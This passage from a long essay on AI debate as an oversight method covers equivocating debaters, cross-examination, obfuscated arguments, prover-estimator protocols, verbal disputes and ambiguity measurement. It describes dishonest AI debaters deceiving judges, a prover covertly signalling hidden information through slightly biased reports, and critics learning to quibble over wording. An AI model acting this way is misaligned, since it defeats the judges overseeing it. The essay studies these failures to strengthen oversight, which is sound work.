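| "Between 5 and 10" leaves out 5 | No, the only such prime is 7 | Yes, three and two make five |
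| "Between 5 and 10" includes 5 | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, the sum counts 5 twice |

The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would point out that the opponent needed the total displacement to increase in an earlier round but is now defending only an increase in the displacement of the ice. The judge then has to compare the two rounds using one short message about an unfamiliar subject. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining the switch did not work reliably, even though displacement is a fairly easy concept.

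Asking "which did you mean?" is enough if a phrase has only two possible meanings, but "the displacement due to the iceberg" had more. It could refer to the ice under the waterline or to the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. "Weight" could then mean mass times gravity or the slightly smaller downward force that remains after buoyancy in air. Each clarification uses words that may need clarifying and takes up some of the judge's attention. If the judge runs out of patience while two readings remain possible, the dishonest debater can still switch between them.

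### Mottes, baileys and straw men

Barnes and colleagues compared the trick to the "motte and bailey", a name that the philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced. A motte is a stone tower on a mound, dank but easy to defend, and the bailey is the pleasant land around it, which has only a ditch to protect it. The defenders live in the bailey, retreat to the motte when attackers come, and move back once they leave. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), Shackel accused postmodernists of treating their claims the same way, by holding an exciting claim until someone challenges it and then retreating to a dull one that nobody disputes.

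The two-sense argument is closer to what Shackel, in the same paper, calls a *Troll's Truism*, a single ambiguous statement that is trivially true in one sense and excitingly false in another. Shackel returned to the difference in a post on the blog Practical Ethics, with the example "morality is socially constructed". This sounds like a radical claim about right and wrong until the speaker explains that "morality" just means people's beliefs about right and wrong. A motte and bailey is a body of claims and need not involve any ambiguous word. Shackel therefore objects to calling it a fallacy or a form of equivocation, though people can use it to commit both.

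The difference affects what a critic should ask. In the train debate, the proposer answered the point about delays by retreating to another of its claims, the one about cancellations, so asking it to define "cancel" would achieve nothing. The critic should ask whether the proposer still stands by its conclusion about commuters.

The proposer's reply was also partly a legitimate correction, because the critic had exaggerated its claim. A debater can say "I only said that..." either to retreat to a motte or to correct a straw man. Shackel describes the literary theorist Stanley Fish defending postmodernists this way, by saying that sociologists of science accept a real world and claim only that people construct their accounts of it. Shackel calls this a retreat, while Fish presented it as what the sociologists had been saying all along. To decide between them, a judge would need to know how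 the sociologists would have explained their claim before anyone attacked it.

### Questioning a copy that doesn't know what comes next

With AI debaters, it is possible to find out. Cross-examination, as Barnes and colleagues designed it, works like this:

1. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater as it is at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent can put a question of up to 200 characters to the copy, which knows nothing about the rest of the debate.
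3. The copy answers in up to 200 characters. The opponent can ask the same question about ten times, and each answer comes from a fresh start.
4. The opponent can use one of these exchanges in place of an argument, and chooses which answer the judge sees.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version of debate in which a debater can, at any point, erase the opponent's memory of the debate and ask it to commit to whether a statement is true or false. Erasing a language model's memory only requires running the model again on a shorter transcript.

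In the prime debate, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of "<", ">" and "=". The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Only one prime fits that definition, so the honest debater attacks the count. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition.

In the iceberg debate, "the iceberg's displacement" could refer to ice and air or to ice alone. If the copies usually say ice alone, the honest debater accepts that the displacement increases but disputes that this makes the water spill over. If they usually say ice and air, the honest debater disputes the claim that the ice and air sink lower, on the grounds that the air has escaped. In both cases, the honest debater has a quotation to use if the opponent changes its mind.

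The two-sense argument depends on the dishonest debater choosing a meaning after seeing which premise is under attack. Cross-examination prevents this because a copy of the debater has to choose a meaning before the opponent decides which premise to attack. If the copies stick to one meaning, one premise is false, and if they don't, the judge can see them contradict each other.

A copy can also refuse to choose, for instance by saying that the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues hoped that the honest debater could rephrase the question and eventually show the judge a plainly unhelpful answer. A debater who won't say whether a claim is true also shouldn't be able to rely on it later. But Barnes and colleagues thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method. They reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they supported this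 with a few worked examples, not a count of how often judges got the answer right.

Part of the difficulty was that people can't be copied. One substitute was to return to the disputed statement whenever an answer surprised the questioner, fix the answer and replay the debate from there, which requires good faith from both sides. Another was to have teams of two. The questioned debater's partner would wait outside, read the debate only up to the disputed statement, and answer the same question. The questioner's partner would then read both answers and guess which came from the person outside, and a correct guess would win the debate. A reader of *Writeup* pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team that expects to win less than half the time has a reason to issue a challenge, even if a wrong guess loses the debate.

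### What cross-examination adds in theory

Under perfect play, cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof, though the proof may be exponentially long. For a problem that takes 100 symbols to state, the proof might have around 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or more than a thousand billion billion billion. NEXP contains all of PSPACE and probably much more.

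Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge computation ends in a certain state, and describes its state at the start, middle and end. The honest debater picks a half that contains an error, the dishonest debater describes the middle of that half, and they continue until one step is left for the judge to check. For a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, this takes only 100 rounds.

This works as long as the judge can read a full description of each state. If a state is larger than the whole transcript, the debater can only describe it loosely, and its description of the middle state may fit an exponential number of states. Some of these follow from the start and others lead to the claimed end, but none does both. The loose description is ambiguous like X in the two-sense argument, but it has far too many meanings for the honest debater to go through.

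Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask for one digit of one state at a time. The copies don't know which half the debate went into, so they can't adjust their answers to suit it. If the copies usually give the same answer to each question, those answers form a complete record of the computation, even though nobody could write it down. The honest debater finds a step where the record breaks the rules of the computation and leads the debate there. If the dishonest debater then changes a digit to make the step work, a copy from the start of the debate will probably contradict it.

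For this to work, the honest debater has to know what the copies would say without asking about every digit. Barnes and colleagues assumed it would know, because both debaters are the same model. Another reader objected that two copies of the same person, given different puzzles, would each concentrate on their own and know little about the other's. One reply was that the debaters could share their internal calculations as well as their weights, so that both sides would be outputs of a single model. Barnes and colleagues also worried that training might be unstable, because a debater has to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, although all of them are the same model and cannot coordinate in secret. They suspected that this game has no equilibrium.

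The later paper *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem in PSPACE, the number of places in the debate that the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed number. One debater writes out the judge's own computation step by step, the other points to an alleged error, and the judge checks that spot. This requires the second debater to know where the error is.

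### Honest debaters also contradict themselves

Language models choose their words partly at random, so even an honest debater will sometimes answer the same question in different ways. Suppose, for illustration, that when asked about the iceberg, copies of an evasive debater answer "ice alone" 60% of the time and "ice and air" 40% of the time. The chance that ten independent answers all agree is 0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so asking ten copies will produce both answers about 99.4% of the time.

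Suppose that copies of an honest debater slip and give an unintended answer 5% of the time. The chance of at least one slip in ten answers is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The rules allow the questioner to show the judge only the slip. The judge has instructions to assume that one debater never lies or misleads, and to rule against any debater who clearly does. A dishonest questioner could win many debates this way against an opponent that meant the same thing throughout.

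An obvious remedy is to show the judge all ten answers. An evasive debater's answers will typically split about six to four, and an honest debater's ten to none or nine to one. If the judge called a debater inconsistent only when at least three answers disagreed with the majority, it would catch the evasive debater 82% of the time and wrongly accuse the honest one about 1% of the time. Under the original rule, where a single contradiction is enough, it would catch the evasive debater 99.4% of the time but wrongly accuse the honest one 40% of the time.

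An evasive debater could respond by giving the same answer 95% of the time and look just like an honest one. But it would then have largely committed itself to one meaning, and the opponent could attack whichever premise is false under that meaning. The full set of answers also makes it harder for the debater to dismiss the majority answer as a slip.

Ten full-length answers to one question could take 2,200 characters, almost nine times the length of an argument. A tally would be shorter, but someone would have to decide which answers mean the same thing, which is the kind of judgement cross-examination was supposed to make easier. Offering fixed options would help, such as "ice alone", "ice and air" or "neither". Yes-or-no questions are easy to count, but a reader pointed out in the discussion of *Writeup* that a debater could always answer yes. The system could prevent this by reversing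 the question for some copies.

The calculation also assumes that slips are independent, which is optimistic for copies of a single model. If a confusing question misleads one copy, it will probably mislead many, and ten answers may then split evenly even though the debater is honest. Another reader had a similar worry about the two-person teams, that a questioner might choose something so abstruse and irrelevant that honest partners would disagree about it. Showing all the answers does not prevent that, so the judge also has to consider whether the question was fair.

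### Flaws that neither debater can find

Cross-examination does little against a debater whose meaning stays the same but whose argument contains an error that nobody can locate. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in *Debate update*. They had met it in their own debates, including one about two pipes squirting water in which Barnes played both sides. The honest side knew that without friction the water had to travel equally far from both pipes, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

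Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim F, a debater chooses another statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and "A implies F". If A is true, the implication is false, and if A is false, the first claim is false. So exactly one of the two claims is wrong, but a debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't say which. Each claim can then be split in two the same way. After two rounds there are four claims and one error, and after ten rounds, 1,024 claims and still only one error.

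These claims have the same form as the two-sense argument, in which X is true and X implies Y. The debater in that argument moves the error by changing what X means. Here the meaning of A is fixed and the error stays in one place, but neither side knows where. Even if copies of the debater answer every question about their meaning clearly and consistently, the honest debater still won't know what to attack.

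An example from number theory shows why a more capable opponent may not help. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number known to be the product of smaller primes, although nobody has published them. The honest debater can use a standard test to prove that these prime factors exist without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but a debater that could reliably tell which could also factor RSA-2048.

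The judge has trouble even when the honest debater admits this and says, "I don't know which step is wrong, but one of them is," because the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof. If the judge checks steps at random, every step of the honest argument will be correct, but so will almost every step of the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano concede that in this example the honest debater might persuade the judge that its own proof is much easier to check. They found it harder to tell the two kinds of argument apart in physics, where honest arguments also ran to dozens of steps and a mistake in any step could invalidate the whole argument.

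The NEXP result does not cover this case because it applies to debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions whose full argument the debaters could have written out and checked. Buhl and colleagues call obfuscated arguments the main way debate might fail to reach the verdict the full argument would support.

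One solution is to accept this limit and make the debaters write out the complete argument. In the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), the honest side needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and humans have to judge only a small, fixed number of steps. However, writing everything out gives up the main attraction of focusing on one disagreement.

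*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead removes the need to find the error. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and its reward depends on being right. Suppose the prover's case needs 100 subclaims to be true and one of them is false, but nobody knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true while maintaining that the whole case fails. If the prover picks a true subclaim, as it probably will, the estimate is only one percentage point too low, so the prover gains almost nothing by saying so.

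The same method can also defeat a correct argument that depends on many subclaims all being true. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only *stable* arguments, meaning that small changes in the probability of each subclaim have only a small effect on the conclusion. The original preprint defined stability incorrectly, which introduced an error into its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

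Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, improved on this with a simpler protocol. In their example, an AI researcher says a modelling assumption is justified because most published papers support it. Suppose the researcher lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the conclusion is wrong, the researcher must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those on its list. A critic that doesn't know where the errors are can therefore pick one listed paper at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim. If the researcher instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single error would overturn the conclusion. The critic may then object that the argument is too sensitive, and the researcher loses.

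When the debate has several levels, the chances of catching a false claim at each level multiply. If the chance is one in four at each of three levels, a single run catches a false claim at least one time in 64, so about 300 runs would catch it 99% of the time. Checking everything would take nearly a million human judgements if each claim had 99 subclaims. Being honest is the best strategy for both sides on every individual question, whatever the opponent does, whereas the guarantee for the estimator in the 2025 protocol holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same arguments if it can only ask humans for their judgements and knows nothing else about how they reach them.

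All of this assumes that each subclaim has one meaning. Suppose the researcher uses "supports the assumption" loosely, so that a paper counts even if it adopts the assumption without testing it. The critic picks papers at random, and the human judge agrees that each one "supports" the assumption in that sense. Every sample passes, although the conclusion requires papers that tested the assumption, because random sampling finds false subclaims and these are true in the loose sense. A cross-examiner could ask what "supports" means before choosing a paper. However, prover-estimator debate doesn't use counterarguments, and the UK AI Security Institute lists as an open problem whether a protocol could bring back counterarguments and cross-examination and still avoid obfuscated arguments.

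### Steering the judge with accurate reports

A debater can also mislead without saying anything false or ambiguous. Barnes and Christiano noticed that a set of true claims could leave the judge with a false impression, and that the honest debater had no single claim to attack. To fix this, they added a question to each round about which answer was better given everything the debaters had said, so that the honest debater could challenge the overall impression. The question only helps if that impression concerns the topic under debate.

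Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied the impressions a judge forms about questions other than the one being debated. Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. There are many ways to prove this, so a debater that wants the judge to blame poor maintenance can choose evidence that points in that direction. The debater still wins, the verdict is still correct, and the opponent has no false claim to expose, but the judge also comes away with a view about the cause, which nobody debated.

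This has been analysed in the version of the 2024 protocol for judgements that vary at random. At each step, the prover reports the probability that the next step of a long computation will come out as 1. The critic can accept the figure or stop the debate and dispute it, in which case the judge takes samples to check whether the error is too large. The rules have to tolerate small errors because nobody can estimate these probabilities perfectly. A prover can use this tolerance to send a signal, by always reporting figures slightly too high to mean one thing or slightly too low to mean the opposite.

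Holland and colleagues show that a small enough bias hardly affects the prover's chance of winning, which stays within about one and a half percentage points of the rate at which the computation outputs yes. But the information revealed about the hidden question grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the bias, until all of it has been revealed. In the least demanding case they consider, the tolerated bias is just under 1/2,400 per step. No single report would arouse suspicion, but the signal could become substantial over several million steps. They proved this for an idealised computation, and did not test whether trained debaters do this or whether a human judge would pick up the signal.

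Their proposed defence lets the critic challenge a run of reports as well as a single one. The judge averages the errors over the last W rounds, keeping track of whether each was too high or too low. Random errors tend to cancel out, leaving any constant bias. The smallest bias this can detect shrinks with the square root of W, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. By their formula, W has to exceed 256 before the check catches any bias that was previously safe from challenge. A prover that reports honestly then wins at least three times in five when its claim is true, while one with a detectable bias wins at most one time in 150. The debaters do no extra sampling in each round, but the judge has to check the whole run.

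The check works against a prover that always leans the same way. But a prover could keep its average error close to zero by leaning towards one side in some rounds and the other side in others, in a pattern that an observer could recognise. Holland and colleagues present the check as a limit on the strategy they studied and do not claim that it prevents a debate from revealing anything else.

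## When do debaters disagree only about words?

A verbal dispute, like the one over "reliable" in the train debate, can arise without either debater cheating. A judge has to recognise such a dispute before dealing with it, which can be hard because the people involved usually think they disagree about the facts.

### Banning the contested word

The philosopher David Chalmers begins *Verbal Disputes* with a puzzle from William James. A man walks around a tree, and a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. People who know where the man and the squirrel were at every moment have nothing more to learn about what happened,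 whichever answer they prefer.

Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly from the parties' disagreement about what some expression in the sentence means. So whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people as well as the sentence. Two people might dispute "The man circled the squirrel" only because they disagree about what "circled" means. But if they agreed that he had circled some animal and disagreed about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, their dispute over the same sentence would be factual. Nobody can sort debate questions into verbal and factual ones without knowing what the debaters already agree on.

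One party to a verbal dispute may be misusing a word. Suppose two people agree that Sue said something false that she believed. One of them says that Sue lied, because they think any false statement is a lie. This is a mistake about English, but Chalmers still counts the dispute as verbal because the two agree about what Sue did. A judge could reasonably rule against the person who misused "lie", but in training that verdict would penalise a model whose account of the events was accurate.

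Asking for definitions seems an obvious remedy, but people often use words competently without being able to define them. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that the whale is a fish while acknowledging that it has lungs and warm blood. He and the naturalist Linnaeus need not disagree about anything except the word, and neither may have an exact definition of "fish" to offer. Chalmers therefore proposes a test that doesn't require definitions, the *method of elimination*:

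1. Ban the contested word and any undisputed synonyms.
2. Ask the parties to state, in the remaining vocabulary, something they still disagree about that is part of the original dispute.
3. If they can, they should argue about that. If they can't, the original dispute was probably verbal.

Roughly, a disagreement that remains after a word is banned is part of the original one if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to settle the original too. Disagreements about how to use the banned word don't count. If two people dispute whether a defendant is a murderer, they may still disagree about who held the knife once "murderer" is banned. If they dispute whether Pluto is a planet, they may have nothing left to disagree about without the word "planet", since both accept the same facts about Pluto's size and orbit.

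When debaters disagree about what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the word with two numbered versions. In the train debate, reliable₁ could mean that the operator cancels few trains, and reliable₂ could mean that few trains run late. The debaters can then agree that the line has become more reliable₁ and less reliable₂. They still disagree about whether commuters get to work on time, so their dispute was only partly verbal. The judge can now focus on that question without deciding what "reliable" means.

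The test can fail when there are no other words for stating the dispute. Suppose two philosophers agree on everything an action involved and everything it caused, but disagree about whether it was right. If they ban "right", they can use "ought" instead, but if they ban every moral word, they can no longer state a disagreement. Chalmers doesn't conclude that their dispute was verbal, because he thinks a few concepts are so basic that nobody can explain a dispute about them in simpler terms. He suggests "ought" and "conscious" as examples. A stubborn debater could use this exception to claim that "reliable" is basic too. Chalmers answers that such concepts are rare. "Car" is not one of them, since two people who agree on everything about an object except whether it is a car plainly have no further fact to discover.

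Chalmers was writing for people who want to understand their disagreement. A debater that loses reward by conceding has no incentive to do so, and can usually find another point to dispute. Cross-examination could help. If a saved copy of the proposer accepts that the line is more reliable₁ and less reliable₂, the judge has good evidence that this part of the dispute was about a word.

### Two solutions or four?

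Mathematics might seem safe from all this, but consider the question "How many solutions does x⁴ = 1 have?" The equation is the same as

(x − 1)(x + 1)(x² + 1) = 0.

The first two factors give the solutions 1 and −1. No real number makes x² + 1 equal to zero, because the square of a real number is never negative. The complex numbers include a number i whose square is −1, so i and −i are also solutions there. The equation has two solutions over the real numbers and four over the complex numbers.

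Suppose the debaters are asked how many solutions x⁴ = 1 has, and the proposer answers "two" while the critic answers "four". If they restate their answers without the word "solutions", the proposer can say that exactly two real numbers have a fourth power of 1, and the critic can say that exactly four complex numbers do. Each can accept the other's statement, so they disagree only about what "solutions" covers. If the critic had claimed that only three complex numbers work, they would still disagree after rewording, and the judge could settle the matter by multiplication.

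Context often decides which numbers the question is about. In a school exercise on real functions, "two" is correct and a critic who insists on four is misreading the question. A debater also can't reasonably answer "infinitely many" by counting solutions in the quaternions, a larger number system, because hardly anyone who asks the question without context means to include those.

If the context doesn't show which numbers are allowed, a judge who picks "two" or "four" is rewarding a guess. Suppose seven in ten such questions come from exercises about real numbers, and the judge marks them accordingly. A model that always answers "two" is rewarded 70% of the time, and one that always answers "four" is rewarded 30% of the time. Neither model is trained to recognize that the answer depends on which numbers are allowed. "Two real solutions, four complex ones" is correct in every case, but neither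 debater can defend it if the debate allows only "two" and "four" as answers.

### When the choice of meaning matters

Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* that separating the meanings and moving on, the response suggested so far, can miss the point of a verbal dispute. Two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste the same chili. Oscar says it's spicy and Callie says it isn't, though they agree on how it tastes. In most kitchens, cooks stop adding spice once they agree to call a dish spicy. Oscar and Callie are therefore arguing about where to set the threshold for "spicy", and the outcome affects whether they add more spice.

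Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, a dispute in which people use a word in competing ways to advocate how everyone should use it. They distinguish it from a dispute about how people already use a word. If a visitor asks what counts as tall in some country, one local may point to Richard Feynman and say "Feynman is tall" while another disagrees, and one of them may be wrong about local usage. No fact about usage similarly settles how spicy a chili has to be or who counts as "rich" for tax purposes.

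Their argument depends on separating what people disagree about from what their sentences literally mean. Suppose one person says that a helium nucleus has one proton and another replies that it has two. On a common though disputed account of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences are true. But the first speaker conveyed that there is exactly one proton, which is false. A judge who compared only the literal meanings would wrongly conclude that the speakers didn't disagree. In the chili case, Oscar thinks they should call the dish spicy and Callie thinks they shouldn't. Nobody can consistently accept both views, so Plunkett and Sundell count this as a genuine disagreement.

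Chalmers accepts that words sometimes matter, as in laws, contracts and labels such as "torture". He also imagines a prize that pays out only if the man goes round the squirrel. The prize gives people a reason to care about the answer, but they can decide who gets it just by settling what "going round" means. AI debate creates such a prize for every question, because the verdict determines the reward. A debater therefore always has a reason to fight over a word, even when the word doesn't matter to anyone outside the debate.

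The judge needs to know how the answer will be used. If the council only wants to know how the trains have run, the judge can report that cancellations fell and delays grew. If the operator's contract promises a bonus for a "more reliable" service, the council has to choose a meaning, and the debaters could usefully argue about what the contract's authors intended or which measure matters more to passengers. Judges in debate experiments usually see a question and a transcript, with little information about why anyone asked the question.

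Letting debaters negotiate the meanings of words is also risky. Suppose a company will carry out a research plan only if the judge finds it "safe". A debater could lower the company's standard by persuading the judge to accept a weaker meaning of "safe", without making a false claim about the plan. The people who will bear the consequences should choose the meaning of such words before the debate begins.

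### Quarrelling over words and drifting together

Debaters with compatible positions may quarrel about wording because a zero-sum reward gives them nothing for agreeing. For example, critics have learned in training to quibble over the wording of problems. Debaters assigned conflicting answers can also reinterpret them until both defend the same position, and the judge then has to choose between two descriptions of it.

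The statements Carro and colleagues gave their debaters show how easily a debate could become a disagreement only about words. One pair concerned attempts to photograph black holes in 2020. According to the true statement, the COVID-19 pandemic prevented a telescope project from capturing a new image of a particular black hole. According to the false one, research on imaging black holes stopped because of the pandemic and a perceived lack of scientific progress. The same model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued both sides. A model trained to be truthful might defend the false statement by talking about the pandemic and saying little about the lack of progress, so both debaters would be talking about the pandemic.

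Carro and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving each debater a general belief to argue from. The debater with the true statement had to argue from the claim that scientists have captured images of a black hole. The debater with the false statement had to argue that a direct image is impossible, because an object that no light can escape would look completely black. Neither could assume the other's general belief or abandon its own statement. The researchers instructed debaters to keep to their assigned view even if it conflicted with their own knowledge.

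This does keep the two sides apart. It also let the researchers test whether reading a debate on one question changed people's answers to a related one, because debaters argued from the same general beliefs across a whole topic. But the rule may also change which question the judge is answering. Anybody who remembers seeing a picture of a black hole can reject the false side's case without learning anything about 2020. The rule forbids the most plausible defence of the false statement, which is that such pictures exist but work stalled that year. The dishonest debater has to defend a larger falsehood than its answer requires, which may make it easier to beat than a debater trained to win. With judges who already share the false general belief, it could be harder to beat instead.

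In another pair, the conflict seems to come from the rule rather than the statements. Both statements are about the US Army's work with the University of Hawai'i. The true version says they are working on 3D bioprinting to treat injured soldiers, and the false version says they are working on 3D printing to manufacture more military equipment. An army could easily do both. The debaters' general beliefs are about whether anyone has managed to print human organs, so they end up disagreeing about that instead. Rewriting the false statement to deny that the Army is working on bioprinting for soldiers would create a direct conflict without adding a second question.

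Carro and colleagues applied the rule to both consultancies and debates, so comparing the two doesn't show how much drift the rule prevented. To use the rule outside an experiment, someone would also have to write suitable general beliefs in advance. For the train debate, these might be "the service has improved" and "the service has got worse". A debater who had to stick to one couldn't give the most accurate answer, that the operator cancels fewer trains but runs them later.

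Debaters can also agree in words while disagreeing in substance, which Chalmers calls verbal agreement. Both might accept that "the train line is reliable", one meaning that trains run and the other that they run on time. In the 2019 physics debates, judges were allowed to assume that a claim was true if both debaters accepted it. A judge who did so here would conclude that the line is reliable, even though the debaters meant different things by "reliable".

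### Judging which answer is better

The team behind the 2019 debates tried to avoid some of these problems by asking judges which of two answers to a question was *better*, rather than whether a claim was true. Some claims are awkward to call either true or false. The team's example was "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so the claim isn't true, but calling it false seems to suggest that France has a king with hair. Under the team's rules, each debater supports its answer with smaller questions and answers, and the opponent can propose a different answer to any of them.

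If the question is whether the king of France is bald, "France has no king" is clearly a better answer than "yes" or "no", and the judge can see this without deciding whether "the king of France is bald" is false. Likewise, if the question is how many solutions an equation has, "two real solutions, four complex ones" is better than "four". Comparing answers this way rewards a debater for noticing and explaining an ambiguity, which a judge who can only mark claims true or false may not do.

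But if one debater says just "two" and the other "four", the judge still has to guess which numbers the question was about. "Better" also depends on what the answer is for, so the word can cause a verbal dispute of its own. One judge might prefer the more complete answer, and another the answer a schoolchild could use.

A comparison also provides less information than a judgement of truth. If one debater says that x⁴ = 1 has three complex solutions and the other says nine, a judge may reasonably prefer "three", and training will reward a wrong answer. In theory, a strong opponent would have said "four" and won, so the method works if debaters can find the best available answer. A developer making a safety case like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched needs to know how often the system is wrong, which a record of beating worse answers doesn't establish.

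The team had a separate remedy for disputes about the wording of the original question. Debaters could ask a *question-definer*, who had read other problems from the same book but had not seen the debate or the answer. Because the definer didn't know which meaning would help which debater, they couldn't favour either. This works for textbook puzzles, which share conventions about what to ignore. The team regarded arguments about the question's meaning as mostly a by-product of its experiments, which seems optimistic, because only the council can explain what it meant by "reliable", and it may never have thought about it.

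A reader of the team's write-up suggested another approach, in which the judge could declare a tie. The reader's example was "Are viruses alive?", a question people have largely dealt with by understanding how viruses work and giving up on a yes-or-no answer. The reader noted that debates might then produce a lot of uninformative ties, and that if the question is which of two actions is right, somebody still has to choose one. A debater that expects to lose would also have a reason to make a clear question look confused.

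### Measuring ambiguity with concrete cases

It would be better to find the ambiguous questions before anyone debates them. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, developed a way to do this for rules and policies. They describe specific cases to people and ask whether the rule permits each one and, separately, whether it prohibits it, rather than asking whether the rule sounds vague. They treat a rule as more ambiguous the more people disagree about these cases.

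Let q be 1 if a rater says that the rule permits a case and 0 otherwise, and let q′ be 1 if the rater says that the rule prohibits it and 0 otherwise. The rater's overall judgement is

x = (q + 1 − q′) / 2.

This is 1 for someone who thinks that the rule permits the case and doesn't prohibit it, and 0 for someone who thinks the reverse. Dong and colleagues ask both questions because people may answer no to each. Their example is the rule "students cannot use AI for their homework" and a student who uses AI to quiz herself on course material. The rule doesn't prohibit this, but it doesn't clearly permit it either, and a rater who answers no twice gets an x of 0.5. If x̄ is the average over all raters, the disagreement about that case is

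d = 4x̄(1 − x̄),

which is 0 if everyone is certain and agrees, and 1 if the average is exactly one half. The rule's ambiguity score is the average of d over all the cases.

The same method could test a debate question. For the council's question, the cases would be invented records of how a line performed after a timetable change, and raters would say whether "yes, it is more reliable" would be correct and whether "no" would be. Suppose that ten raters each choose one or the other:

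| Cancellations | Delays | Raters who say "more reliable" | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Unchanged | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Fewer | Longer | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Unchanged | Shorter | 8 of 10 | 0.64 |
| More | Shorter | 4 of 10 | 0.96 |

The average is 0.65. If the council asked instead whether the operator now cancels a smaller share of its trains, everyone should say yes to the first two cases and no to the others, which would give a score of 0. The method resembles a reversed version of Chalmers's test, which removes the word and checks whether any dispute about the facts remains. Here the raters all have the same facts, so any disagreement is about how to apply the word. But a score of 0 doesn't make the new question the right one, because the council may care more about delays.

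A score of 1 can mean that half the raters say yes and half say no, or that every rater is undecided. Dong and colleagues show how to tell the two cases apart. The question may need more detail if raters are undecided, but if they are sure of opposite answers, someone needs to choose a meaning for it.

People are slow at this. Dong and colleagues tested 20 university policies on speech, with 30 American adults judging each policy against 20 real campus controversies. The typical participant took 18 minutes to judge two policies, so checking one wording takes about four and a half hours of 30 people's combined time. That is practical for an important question but not for the thousands needed for training. The researchers also had language models invent cases and judge the policies in place of people. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking, where 1 would be perfect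 agreement. This is good enough to help choose between wordings, but too weak for deciding whether to discard a question.

Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was worked worse than the case-based ranking. To expose this weakness, Dong and colleagues built a set of policies that sounded clear but divided raters, or sounded vague but did not. On this set, the models' direct ratings were almost the reverse of the case-based ranking. Because the set was built for this purpose, it exaggerates how often the problem would arise, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a judge model's impression that a question is clear.

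They also used the simulated raters to test whether vague statements win wider support. In online consultations in Taiwan and Austria, more ambiguous proposals did not reliably attract more agreement across opposing groups. In a British experiment, people were less likely to agree strongly with ambiguous statements and more likely to agree slightly or stay neutral. This is compatible with the success of vague arguments in the 2019 debates, where debaters could change what they meant when attacked.

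The scores depend heavily on who the raters are. Suppose raters judge whether "two" is the correct answer to "How many solutions does x⁴ = 1 have?" Ten schoolchildren who have met only real numbers will all accept it, and ten mathematicians thinking of complex numbers may all reject it. The disagreement score would then be 0 within each group but 1 for the two groups combined. For a debate, the raters should include both people like those who asked the question and people like the judge, because a question that seems clear to each group may still mean different things to them.

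The measure also can't distinguish an unclear word from a basic disagreement about values. People who know every detail of a case and mean the same thing by "wrong" may still disagree about whether somebody acted wrongly. The question would get a high score, but rewording it until everyone agreed would just replace it with an easier question.

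## Does misstating an opponent work, and does it make arguments escalate?

A critic gains from distorting the proposer's claims only if judges often fail to notice, or if they notice and vote for the critic anyway. Psychologists and linguists have tested both possibilities by having people read arguments in which one speaker misstates the other. Readers usually thought worse of that speaker, but researchers who asked readers to pick a side found no overall effect on the choice.

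### When a straw man persuades people

In 2009, Bizer, Kozak and Holterman showed people statements by two fictitious candidates for public office and asked which candidate they preferred. For some readers, one of the statements contained a straw man. Some readers believed the candidates were running in their own state, and the rest believed they were running in a distant one. According to Younis's *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (2026), the straw man made no difference across the whole sample. It helped the candidate who used it among readers who thought the election was far away, but had no effect on readers who thought it was in their own state.

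Bizer and colleagues concluded that straw men work better on people who have little reason to read carefully. They also looked at readers' personalities, but published summaries disagree about which kind of person the straw man swayed, so the first finding is safer to use. It isn't encouraging for AI debate, because a paid judge who works through dozens of debates on unfamiliar subjects has little personal stake in any of them, though a bonus for correct verdicts might give them one.

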